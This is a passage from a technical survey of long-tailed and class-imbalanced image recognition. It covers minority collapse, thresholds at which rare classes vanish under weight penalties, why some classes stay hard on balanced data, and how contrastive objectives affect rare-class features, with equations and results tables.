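Over-sampling tests how much the geometry matters. In the model, repeating each rare image has the same effect as adding new images, so enough repetition restores the equal angles. On Fashion-MNIST with an imbalance factor of 1,000, over-sampling raised VGG-11's accuracy on five rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2%, but raised ResNet-18's accuracy on three rare classes only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues tried rates of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The highest rate would balance the classes completely, but it never gave the best test accuracy. Evidently, arranging the training images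 symmetrically in feature space does not ensure good features for new images.

### The arrangement before collapse

Thrampoulidis and colleagues worked out the geometry for any finite imbalance factor as the penalty on length goes to zero. The best solution then has the largest margins for a given total squared length. Up to a common scale, every training image has a logit of $1-1/K$ for its own class and $-1/K$ for each other class, regardless of class size, so rare and common training images have equal margins.

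The features and weight vectors that produce these logits do depend on class size. For ten classes, five of them rare, their formulas give the following angles:

| Imbalance factor | Between weight vectors of two rare classes | Between features of two rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4° | 96.4° |
| 10 | 88.1° | 100.8° |
| 100 | 70.2° | 103.2° |
| 1,000 | 47.9° | 104.1° |
| 10,000 | 29.2° | 104.3° |

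The weight vectors of rare classes draw together, as in minority collapse, but their features move slightly farther apart. At an imbalance factor of 100, the head classes' weight vectors are 2.4 times as long as those of the rare classes, which fits the pattern Kang and colleagues observed. The rare classes' features are 2.9 times as long as those of the head classes, which makes up for the shorter weight vectors.

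In this solution, the rare classes have close weight vectors but well-separated features, so close weight vectors are not evidence of merged features. The compensation works only for features fitted to the training images. A new image from a rare class loses some of its margin if its features are shorter or point in a different direction.

ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks, trained on three ten-class datasets with imbalance factors up to 100, classified all their training images correctly and moved closer to this geometry than to equal angles. They converged more slowly at higher imbalance, and their features matched the predicted geometry less well than their weight vectors did.

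### The size at which a class vanishes

With a penalty of fixed strength, a class can be too small to be worth representing. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, found the exact threshold for a free-feature model with squared loss, one linear classifier and no bias terms. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\|WH-Y\|^2+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|^2 ,$$

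where $Y$ holds the correct outputs, 1 for an image's own class and 0 for the others. The constants $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ set the strength of the penalties on the classifier and the features.

At the best solution, the vectors of different classes are at right angles, so we can handle each class separately. Let $p$ be the score that a class of $n$ images gets for its own label.

1. The class's share of the loss is $\frac{n}{2N}(1-p)^2$.
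2. A score of $p$ requires a weight vector of length $w$ and features of length $h$ with $wh=p$. The penalty is $\tfrac12\lambda_W w^2+\tfrac12 n\lambda_H h^2$, and its smallest possible value is $p\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$.
3. Raising $p$ slightly above zero lowers the loss at a rate of $n/N$ and raises the penalty at a rate of $\sqrt{n\lambda_W\lambda_H}$.

If the penalty rises faster, the best choice is $p=0$, and both the features and the weight vector of the class shrink to zero. This happens when

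$$\frac{N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H}{n}>1 .$$

Otherwise the score is $p = 1-\sqrt{N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H/n}$. With 10,000 images in total, this gives:

| $\lambda_W\lambda_H$ | Score, class of 50 | Score, class of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-7}$ | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0.90 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0 | 0 |

The class of 50 vanishes once the product passes $5\times10^{-7}$, a hundredth of what it takes to remove the class of 5,000. Before it vanishes, it keeps its own direction at right angles to all the others, and only its length shrinks. (Adding more linear layers to the model changes the threshold.)

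The result is nearly the same for cross-entropy. In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, Hong and Ling (2023) study two class sizes and find that the rare classes merge under the same condition. When they first merge, the rare classes share one set of logits that still distinguishes them from the head classes. As the penalty increases further, those logits become zero, and eventually the head classes collapse as well.

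Many networks end their backbone with a ReLU, which turns negative values into zeros. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, therefore require all features to be non-negative. Under this constraint, a class vanishes when $n \le N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H\,K/(K-1)$. With ten classes, the class of 50 vanishes when $\lambda_W\lambda_H$ reaches $4.5\times10^{-7}$. A rare class above the threshold size has mean features at right angles to those of every other class, as a head class does. The weight vectors of rare classes are again closer together than those of head classes.

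### Why the papers seem to disagree about finite imbalance

The thresholds depend on how the objective is written. In the three threshold papers, the loss is an average over the $N$ images but the feature penalty is a sum. Doubling the number of images in every class with the same $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ therefore doubles $N^2\lambda_W\lambda_H/n$ and makes collapse more likely, even though the imbalance is unchanged. If the feature penalty were also an average, the condition would become $\lambda_W\lambda_H>n/N$, which depends only on the class's share of the data. Hong and Ling show that if $N\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}$ and the imbalance factor stay fixed as the dataset grows, the angles approach equality again, but the distortion shrinks only like $1/\log N$.

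This also explains why Fang and colleagues found collapse at a finite imbalance factor, while Thrampoulidis and colleagues rule it out when the penalty is small. Thrampoulidis and colleagues sum the loss over images and use one strength $\lambda$ for both penalties. In their convention, Hong and Ling's condition becomes $\lambda>\sqrt{n_B}$, where $n_B$ is the size of a rare class. Since a class has at least one image, no collapse can occur with $\lambda$ below 1, however many images the head classes have. Fang and colleagues' networks minimise an average loss with fixed weight decay. As the rare classes' share of that average falls, the penalty stays the same and at some point outweighs their contribution to the loss. With no penalty, minority collapse occurs only in the limit of infinite imbalance.

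Hong and Ling tested their threshold by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with direct penalties on the features and the classifier and no other weight decay. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, the theory predicts that the rare classes merge at $\sqrt{\lambda_W\lambda_H}=\sqrt{100}/3{,}000\approx0.0033$, and the rare classes did merge there. In another run, Hong and Ling fixed this quantity at 0.005 and added images to the head classes. The rare classes merged when the head classes reached about 300 images each, again as predicted.

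Minority collapse therefore doesn't require extreme imbalance. An imbalance factor of 3 was enough here because the penalty on the classifier was 0.05, a hundred times the weight decay of 0.0005 in Fang and colleagues' main experiments. The theory was less accurate about the point where all classes collapse. With three head classes and seven rare ones, it predicted 0.0102, but the network collapsed somewhere between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

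### Is this what happens on the usual benchmarks?

With ordinary weight decay, rare classes in Fang and colleagues' networks collapsed only at imbalance factors of around 1,000 or more, whereas the standard benchmarks have factors of 100 to 996. Those lower factors alone don't rule out collapse, because the thresholds also depend on class size, the total number of images and the penalty. In ImageNet-LT, for example, the smallest classes each make up only 0.004% of the images.

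Accuracy after retraining the classifier is better evidence. If the features of ImageNet-LT's 136 Few classes had all merged, no classifier could average more than 1/136, or 0.7%, on them. Kang and colleagues' retrained classifier reached 27.0%, so most of these classes had not merged. The smallest ones might still have merged, since the group average doesn't show accuracy on individual classes.

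Rare classes can also have much worse features without collapsing. Dablain and colleagues used an oracle classifier test and found a large shortfall in the features at an imbalance factor of 100. At the same factor, Thrampoulidis and colleagues' networks classified every training image correctly, which they couldn't have done if classes had merged. The feature deviation that Ye and colleagues measured can also occur without classes merging.

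Free-feature models can't describe feature deviation, because they contain only training images. Without a rule that turns a new image into features, they can't predict whether it will land near its class mean. Hong and Ling leave the link to test error open, and cite an empirical finding that the collapse seen on training images does not appear on the test images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. It is therefore also uncertain how much methods that fix the classifier's weight vectors at equal angles help with new images from rare classes.

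The models also leave out features that classes share, and these shared features probably explain Van Horn and Perona's result. Each free feature vector belongs to a single training image, so the model can't learn what a rare bird looks like from images of common birds.

The models' predictions also don't depend on the content of the images. For given class sizes and penalties, they predict the same outcome whether a rare species looks like nothing else in the dataset or differs from a common one only by a stripe on the wing.

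## Why are some classes hard even when every class has the same number of examples?

When all classes are the same size, the free-feature models predict that every class has the same margin. Real networks, however, perform much better on new images from some classes than from others. In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on balanced datasets, ranked the classes by accuracy and divided them into thirds. The table gives accuracy in percent. ViT-B is a vision transformer, and both ImageNet rows use the ranking from ResNet-50.

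| Network and dataset | Easy third | Middle third | Hard third | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 100 | 20 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 98 | 57 |

Chance explains only a small part of the differences in accuracy between classes. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so measured accuracies would vary even if all 1,000 classes were equally hard. At ResNet-50's overall accuracy of 77.8%, the top third of classes by measured accuracy would then score about 13 points higher than the bottom third, and the worst class would score around 57%. The actual gap is 34 points, and the worst class ("screen") scores 16%.

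*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* reports that a ResNet-18 recognises 95% of motorcycles but only 51% of boys in the original, balanced CIFAR-100. The dataset also has classes for girls, babies, men and women, and its images are only 32 pixels wide.

Logit adjustment can't help when classes have equal frequencies, because it subtracts the same number from every logit. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, make the same point about losses designed for long-tailed data. With equal priors, Balanced Softmax becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and LDAM gives every class the same margin.

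### Is the classifier or the backbone at fault?

Cui and colleagues looked for the kinds of classifier bias that researchers had found in long-tailed networks.

On ImageNet-LT, the classifier's weight vectors are longer for classes with more examples. On balanced ImageNet, their lengths are already about equal, but per-class accuracy still ranges from 16% to 100%.

Next, Cui and colleagues measured the angles between weight vectors. Most hard classes had larger angles than easy ones, although one might expect a hard class's vector to be close to those of other classes. They suggest that when two classes look alike, cross-entropy pushes their weight vectors apart without making the features much easier to distinguish.

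Cui and colleagues also replaced the classifier. In one test, they labelled each image by a vote among its 20 nearest neighbours in the training set. In another, they trained the network with a fixed classifier whose weight vectors had equal lengths and equal angles between them, the arrangement found in neural collapse. Accuracy remained very uneven across classes in both tests, so they conclude that the problem is in the representation.

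Class difficulty differs from feature-space bias, which is measured by comparing long-tailed with balanced training and is therefore zero when the training data are balanced. The original classifier learned from well over a thousand images of most classes, so it is already close to an oracle classifier. The accuracies in the table are therefore rough estimates of $A(f_{\text{balanced}},c)$, and the differences between them reflect class difficulty.

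Cui and colleagues contrast this with long-tailed recognition, where they attribute much of the failure to the classifier. Retraining the classifier on ImageNet-LT helped the rare classes, as it did in the decoupling experiments. This improvement doesn't rule out damage to the features, which Dablain and colleagues found with their oracle test.

### Hard classes attract wrong predictions

Class imbalance and class difficulty also produce different mistakes. On a balanced test set, a network trained on long-tailed data without correction predicts tail classes too rarely, and its wrong predictions tend to be head classes. Cui and colleagues found that when the training data is balanced, the wrong predictions tend to be hard classes, mostly on images of other hard classes.

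They explain this with an identity that holds when training has converged. Let $p_c(x_i)$ be the probability the network gives class $c$ for training image $i$. Then

$$\underbrace{\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}p_c(x_i)}_{\text{images of class }c}+\underbrace{\sum_{i:\,y_i\neq c}p_c(x_i)}_{\text{images of other classes}}=n_c.$$

Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, and the network gives the correct answer an average probability of 95% on images of the easy class and 60% on images of the hard class. These probabilities add up to 950 for the easy class and 600 for the hard class. For each class's total to reach 1,000, images of other classes must contribute a total probability of 50 to the easy class and 400 to the hard class.

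Cui and colleagues argue that these false positives dominate training for the hard class and so cause its low accuracy. The identity doesn't establish that they are the cause, because it only requires a class to gain as much probability from other classes' images as it loses on its own images. A hard class can therefore attract many wrong predictions while the network predicts it about as often as it occurs.

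### Labels and variety

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each image one label, even when a photograph shows both a keyboard and a monitor. ImageNet-ReaL relabels the test images and allows several correct answers. With these labels, accuracy on the worst class rises from 16% to 45%, so much of that class's apparent failure comes from how the test counts errors. But 45% is still far below the best class's 100%, so ambiguous labels are only part of the explanation.

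Another cause is variety within a class. Cui and colleagues found that the features of hard classes vary more than those of easy ones. The easy classes include ostriches, macaws and trilobites, which usually appear in simple scenes. "Velvet" is a hard class because its images can show bags or clothes for people or pets, and so look like images of other classes.

Equal class counts do not guarantee that the training set covers every class equally well, because a class with plenty of images can still have few of a particular kind. If 950 of 1,000 velvet images show clothes and 50 show bags, velvet bags are in effect a small class of their own. Pukowski and Osmani, who wrote the CIFAR resampling study, trace this idea to 1989 work by Holte and colleagues on "small disjuncts", the small clusters within a class that are harder to learn.

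### How spread turns into error

*Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (Kaushik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives the error of each class from the spread of its features. In its model, two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, have normally distributed features with means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_{+1}$ and $\Sigma_{-1}$. A linear classifier with weights $\hat\theta$ predicts the sign of $x^\top\hat\theta$.

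1. For an image of class $y$, the product $y\,x^\top\hat\theta$ is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.
2. This product is normally distributed with mean $\hat\theta^\top\theta^*$ and variance $\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_y\hat\theta$.
3. The error rate is the probability that it falls below zero:

$$P(\text{error}\,|\,y)=Q\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta^\top\theta^*}{\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_y\hat\theta}}\right),$$

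where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

The numerator is the same for both classes. The denominator is the standard deviation of the class's features in the direction the classifier uses, so the class with more spread in that direction has the higher error. A class's spectrum is the set of eigenvalues of $\Sigma_y$, which are the variances along its main axes. Kaushik and colleagues call a difference in spectra between classes spectral imbalance.

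Suppose two equally common classes are separated by a single feature, with means 2 and −2 and standard deviations 1 and 2. A boundary at zero misclassifies 2.3% of the compact class and 15.9% of the spread-out one. Moving the boundary to 0.67 brings both error rates to 9.1%. The average error stays at 9.1% because the easy class's error rises by about as much as the hard class's falls. In this example, shifting the classifier's boundary can close the gap without improving the features.

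Kaushik and colleagues also work out the error of a classifier learned from data, in the limit where the number of features and the number of examples grow together. They then examine cases with equal class counts. In one, multiplying all of one class's variances by the same factor raises that class's error severely and the other's somewhat, because both depend on the same learned classifier. In another, they vary how many of one class's features have a large variance. The gap between the classes is smallest when their spectra match, but both classes do best when all the variances of the varied class are small.

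To test the idea on real features, they examined 11 pretrained networks on ImageNet and correlated each eigenvalue with class accuracy. The strongest correlation for each network averaged −0.69, so even the most predictive eigenvalue typically explains only about half of the variation in accuracy between classes. Networks whose spectra differed more between classes also tended to have larger accuracy gaps, with a correlation of 0.90.

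These correlations don't show that spread causes the errors. A network that has failed to learn what the images of a class have in common will scatter their features, so the spread may be a symptom of that failure. Kaushik and colleagues note that their theory takes the features as given and doesn't explain how training produces the imbalance.

Difficulty also depends on the network. On average, 31% of the classes moved by more than 100 places in the accuracy ranking from one network to another. Some of that movement is noise, because where many classes have similar accuracy, a difference of two or three test images out of 50 is probably enough to move a class that far.

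### Frequency and difficulty in detection and segmentation

Some researchers working with underwater photographs were too quick to blame low accuracy on scarcity. Scallops make up 3% of the labelled animals in the DUO dataset, and sea urchins make up 67%. Wille, Fischer and Raine (2025), in *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?*, list eight earlier studies in which scallops had the lowest accuracy of the four species. Three of those studies attributed this to the small number of scallops.

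Wille and colleagues trained a separate detector for each species and cut every training set to the number of examples available for scallops. Scallops still had the lowest accuracy. Each detector had only one species to find, so confusion with other species could not be the cause. The main problem was telling animals from the background, especially for well-camouflaged species.

They then cut the training sets further, to as little as a quarter of that size. Accuracy fell only a little for starfish and sea urchins, but sharply for scallops and sea cucumbers. A class's difficulty therefore affects both its accuracy at a given training-set size and how much accuracy it loses when examples are scarce. A model trained on a long-tailed dataset would lose more accuracy if scallops were a rare class than if starfish were, even with the same class counts.

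In medical images, too, how common a class is can be a poor guide to how hard it is. Rathukohe Mudiyanselage and Cheung (2026), in *Learning Class Difficulty via Dynamic Focal Attention for Histopathology Segmentation*, measured how well a network outlines different kinds of tissue with the Dice score, which runs from 0 (no overlap with the correct region) to 100 (a perfect match). In breast cancer images, inflammatory tissue and dead tissue each make up about 8% of the pixels, but their scores differ by 22 points. In brain images, the outermost layer of the cortex has 3.0% of the pixels and scores 13.2 points higher than the surrounding membranes, which have 6.4%.

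Frequency still matters in the brain images. Without focal loss, the network scored zero on both of these tissues, and the 13.2-point difference appeared only when focal loss was added. Pixel counts are also a rough measure of how much data a class has, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing. The brain dataset comes from only ten slides.

The network in that study can also learn a separate bias for each tissue, which raises or lowers the tissue's influence while the network combines its features. It learned a bias of 0.41 for inflammatory tissue and 0.07 for dead tissue, whereas a rule based on frequency would treat the two alike. The score for inflammatory tissue rose from 55.4 to 64.9, but a bias computed from frequency alone had already raised it to 62.3. The gap between the two tissues' scores narrowed only from 22 points to 19.

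In *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.17 between the number of objects in a class and detection accuracy across the 20 classes of the Pascal VOC dataset. With so few classes, the true correlation could be anything from fairly strongly negative to weakly positive, but the estimate gives no sign that common classes do better. Accuracy was lower for classes with more varied features and higher for classes whose objects covered a larger total area. In one of their networks, accuracy was 89.5% for cats and 52.7% for potted plants.

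### Giving hard classes more weight or more images

Cui and colleagues adapted two corrections for long-tailed data to class difficulty by replacing class frequency with the average probability the network gives to the correct class on held-out images. The version based on logit adjustment raised accuracy on the hard third of ImageNet by 2.0 points, but lowered it by 1.4 on the easy third and 1.3 on the middle third. Overall accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.6%. This is the same kind of trade-off as moving the boundary in the two-class example.

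Better training of the backbone raised accuracy in all three groups. Combining several kinds of data augmentation raised a ViT-B's accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9% on the hard third and from 94.0% to 95.4% on the easy third. Cui and colleagues describe this as an improvement in fairness because the hard classes gained more percentage points, but those classes also had more errors to remove. Augmentation eliminated 13% of the errors on the hard third and 23% of those on the easy third, so the easy classes had the larger relative improvement.

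Zhu and colleagues choose a margin for each class according to its features. Their bound on the test error contains a sum of the form

$$\sum_k \frac{a_k}{\gamma_k^2},$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the margin of class $k$ and $a_k$ is the average squared length of its feature vectors. This length grows with both the spread of the class and the distance of its mean from zero. If the average margin is fixed, the sum is smallest when $\gamma_k$ is proportional to $a_k^{1/3}$, so a class with eight times the value of $a_k$ gets twice the margin. The loss divides the logits of each image by the margin of its class, and a second term pulls together images of the same class that lie far apart. Zhu and colleagues report better accuracy on hard classes across seven datasets, with moderate gains on easy classes too.

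Pukowski and Osmani instead gave the hard classes more images. Their method has three steps:

1. Train ten networks and record each training image's margin (the correct logit minus the highest other logit) after every epoch. A low average margin marks a hard image, and a class's difficulty is the average over its images.
2. Set new class sizes in proportion to difficulty, keeping the total about the same.
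3. Remove the easiest images from the easy classes and add images to the hard ones.

They measured the gap in average recall between the classes they had shrunk and those they had enlarged. When they added images chosen from the hardest that a diffusion model had generated, the gap fell by about a third on CIFAR-10, from 0.043 to 0.029, and from 0.165 to 0.138 on CIFAR-100, though elsewhere they put the CIFAR-100 reduction at only about 0.01. Choosing generated images at random was roughly half as effective. Average recall rose slightly with the hardest images.

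Duplicating existing images or interpolating between them with SMOTE changed little on the full datasets. On reduced versions of CIFAR-100, both methods narrowed the gap but usually lowered average recall. Adding real images that had been left out of those reduced versions worked best, narrowing the gap by about 0.04.

Resampling makes hard classes more common in the training data, which raises their prior. The network then predicts them more often, which increases their recall and reduces their precision. Pukowski and Osmani found that differences in precision between classes widened. The higher prior probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because duplicating examples changes the class counts in the same way and helps much less. Applying prior correction after the resampling would show how much of the improvement comes from better features. Even with the hardest generated images,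 more than four-fifths of the gap on CIFAR-100 remained.

### Features that mark only one class

A network can also do well on one class by relying on a feature that does little to identify the other. *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (Zuo, Mak and colleagues, 2025) calls this class-feature bias and defines it as reliance on features that correlate strongly with only some of the classes. Its example is a model that diagnoses diabetes from body mass index. Diabetic patients often have a high index, but many people with a high index do not have diabetes.

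The paper's formal definition requires a feature that changes the probability of some classes but not others. This is possible only with three or more classes, because when there are two, their probabilities add up to one and changing one changes the other. The paper deals mainly with two classes, so its toy experiment is a better guide to what the term means.

Each sample in the experiment has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with values near 0 or 5. $f_1$ is equally useful for both classes in the training and test data. In the training data, negative samples have $f_2$ near 5, while positive samples can have either value. A classifier that labels a sample negative whenever $f_2$ is near 5 gets all the negatives right but misses many positives. In both test sets, $f_2$ carries no information about the class.

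The table compares ordinary training with a method that equalises the losses of the two classes. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column gives the size of the weight on $f_2$ divided by the weight on $f_1$.

| Positive share of training data | Method | Test 1, negative | Test 1, positive | Test 2, negative | Test 2, positive | Relative weight on $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Ordinary | 88.0 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 82.5 | 0.60 |
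| 50% | Equalised losses | 87.6 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 84.5 | 0.29 |
| 10% | Ordinary | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 1.13 |
| 10% | Equalised losses | 88.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 84.1 | 0.41 |

With balanced data, ordinary training puts considerable weight on $f_2$, and accuracy falls on positives in the first test set and on negatives in the second. When positives are cut to 10% of the data, the classifier labels nearly everything negative, mostly because of the class prior. Even if a feature sorts 85% of each class correctly, a sample that looks positive on that feature has only a 39% chance of being positive at this prior. The relative weight on $f_2$ also nearly doubles. Subtracting the log priors would move the boundary but leave this weight unchanged.

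Zuo and colleagues treat a gap between the two classes' average losses as a warning sign, and they give two causes for the gap. A class-specific feature lowers the loss of the class it marks, and imbalance raises the loss of the minority class because the model makes too little use of the information about that class. Losses of 0.3 on one class and 0.9 on the other could come from either cause, or simply from one class being harder to classify. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the more spread-out class has more errors even though the only feature is useful for both classes.

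Their method adds a penalty on the difference to a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\alpha\,\big|L_{\text{pos}}-L_{\text{neg}}\big| + w_{\text{pos}}L_{\text{pos}}+w_{\text{neg}}L_{\text{neg}}.$$

The weights $w$ add up to one and favour the class with the higher loss, strongly at the start of training and less so later. In most experiments, $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises, so the penalty takes effect once the model has begun to learn.

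The penalty also causes the method's main drawback. It adds $\alpha$ to the weight of the class with the higher loss and subtracts $\alpha$ from the weight of the other. If both weights are about 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 1, the totals are 1.5 and −0.5. The negative weight makes training increase the loss of the better class. Zuo and colleagues intend this, because it encourages the model to drop a feature that serves only one class. But if the better class is simply easier, the method may needlessly reduce accuracy on it.

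They tested the method on three speech datasets and two image datasets. The scores are macro F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, and those for the new method include the standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset and task | Training examples, positive / negative | Ordinary | Class-weighted | Equalised losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, depression from speech | 31 / 76 | always negative | 0.483 | 0.627 ± 0.044 |
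| MODMA, depression from speech | 9 / 12 | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.782 ± 0.070 |
| ADReSS, dementia from speech | 37 / 33 | 0.493 | 0.489 | 0.530 ± 0.012 |
| BreastMNIST, breast ultrasound | 399 / 147 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.833 ± 0.029 |
| RetinaMNIST, diabetic eye disease | 260 / 820 | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.682 ± 0.038 |

The average improved on every dataset, but the gain was large only on DAIC-WOZ. There, the F1 score for depressed patients rose from 0.244 with class weights to 0.510, and the score for the others, which was already higher, also rose slightly. The gains on MODMA and the two image datasets are smaller than the variation between runs. On ADReSS, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the score of 0.530 is barely better than guessing.

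There is little evidence that the method corrects anything other than imbalance. In a direct comparison on 100 RetinaMNIST images, the score rose by 0.036 when a quarter of the images were positive and by 0.012 when half were. The second gain is well within the variation between runs. Outside the toy experiment, Zuo and colleagues did not measure which features the models relied on.

They expect the method to become less effective as the number of classes grows, because few features are informative about all of them. A classifier for hundreds of bird species needs features that identify one species but carry little information about the others. If training discouraged those features, rare species that can be identified only by a single distinctive marking could become even harder to recognise.

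## Can a different training objective give rare classes better features?

Cross-entropy and its re-balanced versions compare logits with labels and shape the features only indirectly. Other objectives act on the features directly by setting distances between images, fixing a direction for each class, or limiting the size of the network's weights. Many of these methods also include a prior correction, so retraining the classifier on frozen features is again a better test of the features than the Few score. Where researchers have run this test, rare classes gain about as much as common ones, or less.

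### Why head classes dominate contrastive learning

Supervised contrastive learning (SCL) trains the backbone on pairs of images. It pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes all others apart. Every feature vector has length one, so only its direction matters. For an image $i$ of class $y$, called the anchor, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{B_y-1}\sum_{j\in y,\;j\neq i}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/T}},$$

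where $B_y$ is the number of images of class $y$ in the batch, and the denominator runs over the rest of the batch. A lower temperature $T$ makes the loss concentrate on the most similar images.

In supervised contrastive learning, each image serves as an anchor, so a class counts in proportion to its size, as it does in cross-entropy. Most of the terms in the denominator also come from head classes, so the loss pushes a tail image away from head classes but hardly at all from other tail classes. *Targeted Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with planes, cats and dogs. The three class centres spread out evenly when the classes were the same size, but when one class had 100 times as many images as each of the others, the two small classes began to merge. *BCE3S* (2025) attributes this problem to the softmax form of these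 losses, which scores each similarity relative to all the others.

Tail classes also supply very few pairs of different images. In *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data*, Jeong, Sohn and Lee (2026) train on ImageNet-LT for 90 epochs with batches of 256 images. With these settings, the largest class provides about four such pairs per batch, while a class of five images should have two of them in the same batch only about twice in the training run. The loss can still pair an image with an altered copy of itself, but that reveals little about how the class varies.

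### Equal numbers of partners and fixed targets

Kang and colleagues' 2021 study of balanced feature spaces introduced k-positive contrastive learning (KCL), which gives every anchor the same number of same-class partners. Li and colleagues added fixed targets to it, and call the result targeted supervised contrastive learning (TSC):

1. Before training, place one target $t_c$ per class on the sphere, as far apart as possible, by minimising $\frac1K\sum_c\log\sum_j e^{t_c\cdot t_j/T}$.
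2. During training, keep a running average of each class's features and match classes to targets so that the distances are as small as possible overall.
3. Add a term to the contrastive loss that pulls each image towards its class's target and away from the other targets.

They then froze the backbone and trained a linear classifier with class-balanced sampling. The other rows of the table also use retrained classifiers, on ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50:

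| How the backbone was trained | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (cRT) | 58.8 | 44.0 | 26.1 | 47.3 |
| SCL | 61.4 | 47.0 | 28.2 | 49.8 |
| KCL | 62.4 | 49.0 | 29.5 | 51.5 |
| TSC, random targets | 61.8 | 48.1 | 29.2 | 50.8 |
| TSC, matched targets | 63.5 | 49.7 | 30.4 | 52.4 |

The differences between rows come mostly from the features. TSC beats cross-entropy by 4.7 points on Many, 5.7 on Medium and 4.3 on Few, so its features are better for all three groups. These gains are weak evidence of reduced feature-space bias, because the same objective might improve balanced training just as much.

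Spreading the classes out did little for accuracy by itself. For the Few classes, the average distance from a class centre to its ten nearest neighbours rose from 0.87 with KCL to 1.05 with TSC, but accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Class-balanced sampling lowered KCL's accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 42.8% to 41.5%.

The random targets did worse than KCL in every group because they could place similar classes, such as deer and horses, far apart. Matching avoids this only when the feature space has too few dimensions to keep all the targets equally far apart. With at least $K-1$ dimensions, the targets form the equal-angle pattern of neural collapse, so matching can't place similar classes closer together than dissimilar ones.

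### Balancing the contrastive loss

Balanced contrastive learning (BCL), a method from 2022, averages the denominator within each class:

$$\sum_{k}\frac{1}{B_k}\sum_{m\in k}e^{z_i\cdot z_m/T}.$$

BCL gives every class equal weight in pushing the anchor away. It also adds a learned centre for each class to every batch, so that a tail image still has a positive to pair with when it is the only one of its class in the batch.

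The original paper argued that the loss is lowest when all classes are at equal angles, but Jeong and colleagues prove that this fails when class sizes differ. Setting $T=1$, their argument runs as follows:

1. For given class centres $\bar z_y$, the loss is lowest when each class shrinks to its centre. It is then $\frac1B\sum_y B_y\log\big(1+e^{-1}\sum_{k\neq y}e^{\bar z_y\cdot\bar z_k}\big)$, where $B$ is the batch size.
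2. At equal angles, the logarithm is the same for every class, so the force between classes $y$ and $k$ is proportional to $B_y+B_k$.
3. The arrangement is stable only if all the forces on a class are equally strong, which unequal class sizes rule out.

For three classes with 200, 2 and 2 images in the batch, the force between the large class and a small one under BCL is about 50 times the force between the two small ones. Under SCL the ratio is about 62, so BCL removes little of the imbalance. Jeong and colleagues' fully balanced contrastive learning (FBCL) makes all the forces equal by averaging the anchors' losses within each class before averaging over classes.

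Their theory assumes that every batch contains every class. In practice, FBCL can balance only the anchors that are in the batch, and few of them come from tail classes. The next table gives ImageNet-LT accuracies with a ResNet-50. The SimCLR, SCL, BCL and FBCL rows are for a logit-adjusted classifier trained with an added contrastive loss. SimCLR's contrastive loss doesn't use labels.

| Method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
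|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit adjustment alone | 62.8 | 49.0 | 31.8 | 52.0 |
| SimCLR | 65.0 | 52.6 | 36.2 | 55.2 |
| SCL | 65.8 | 53.3 | 36.1 | 55.8 |
| BCL | 65.8 | 53.7 | 36.2 | 56.0 |
| FBCL | 66.4 | 54.1 | 37.5 | 56.6 |
| PaCo, 90 epochs | 55.3 | 50.2 | 26.7 | 48.9 |
| ProCo | 66.5 | 54.8 | 38.1 | 57.1 |
| ProCo with FBCL's averaging | 66.8 | 55.2 | 38.8 | 57.4 |
| DBM with FBCL | 64.9 | 54.5 | 42.3 | 56.9 |

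The label-free SimCLR loss already gives most of the gain over logit adjustment. The first row isn't from a matched run, so some of that gain may come from stronger data augmentation. Going from SimCLR to FBCL adds 1.4 points on Many, 1.5 on Medium and 1.3 on Few, so the balancing doesn't favour rare classes.

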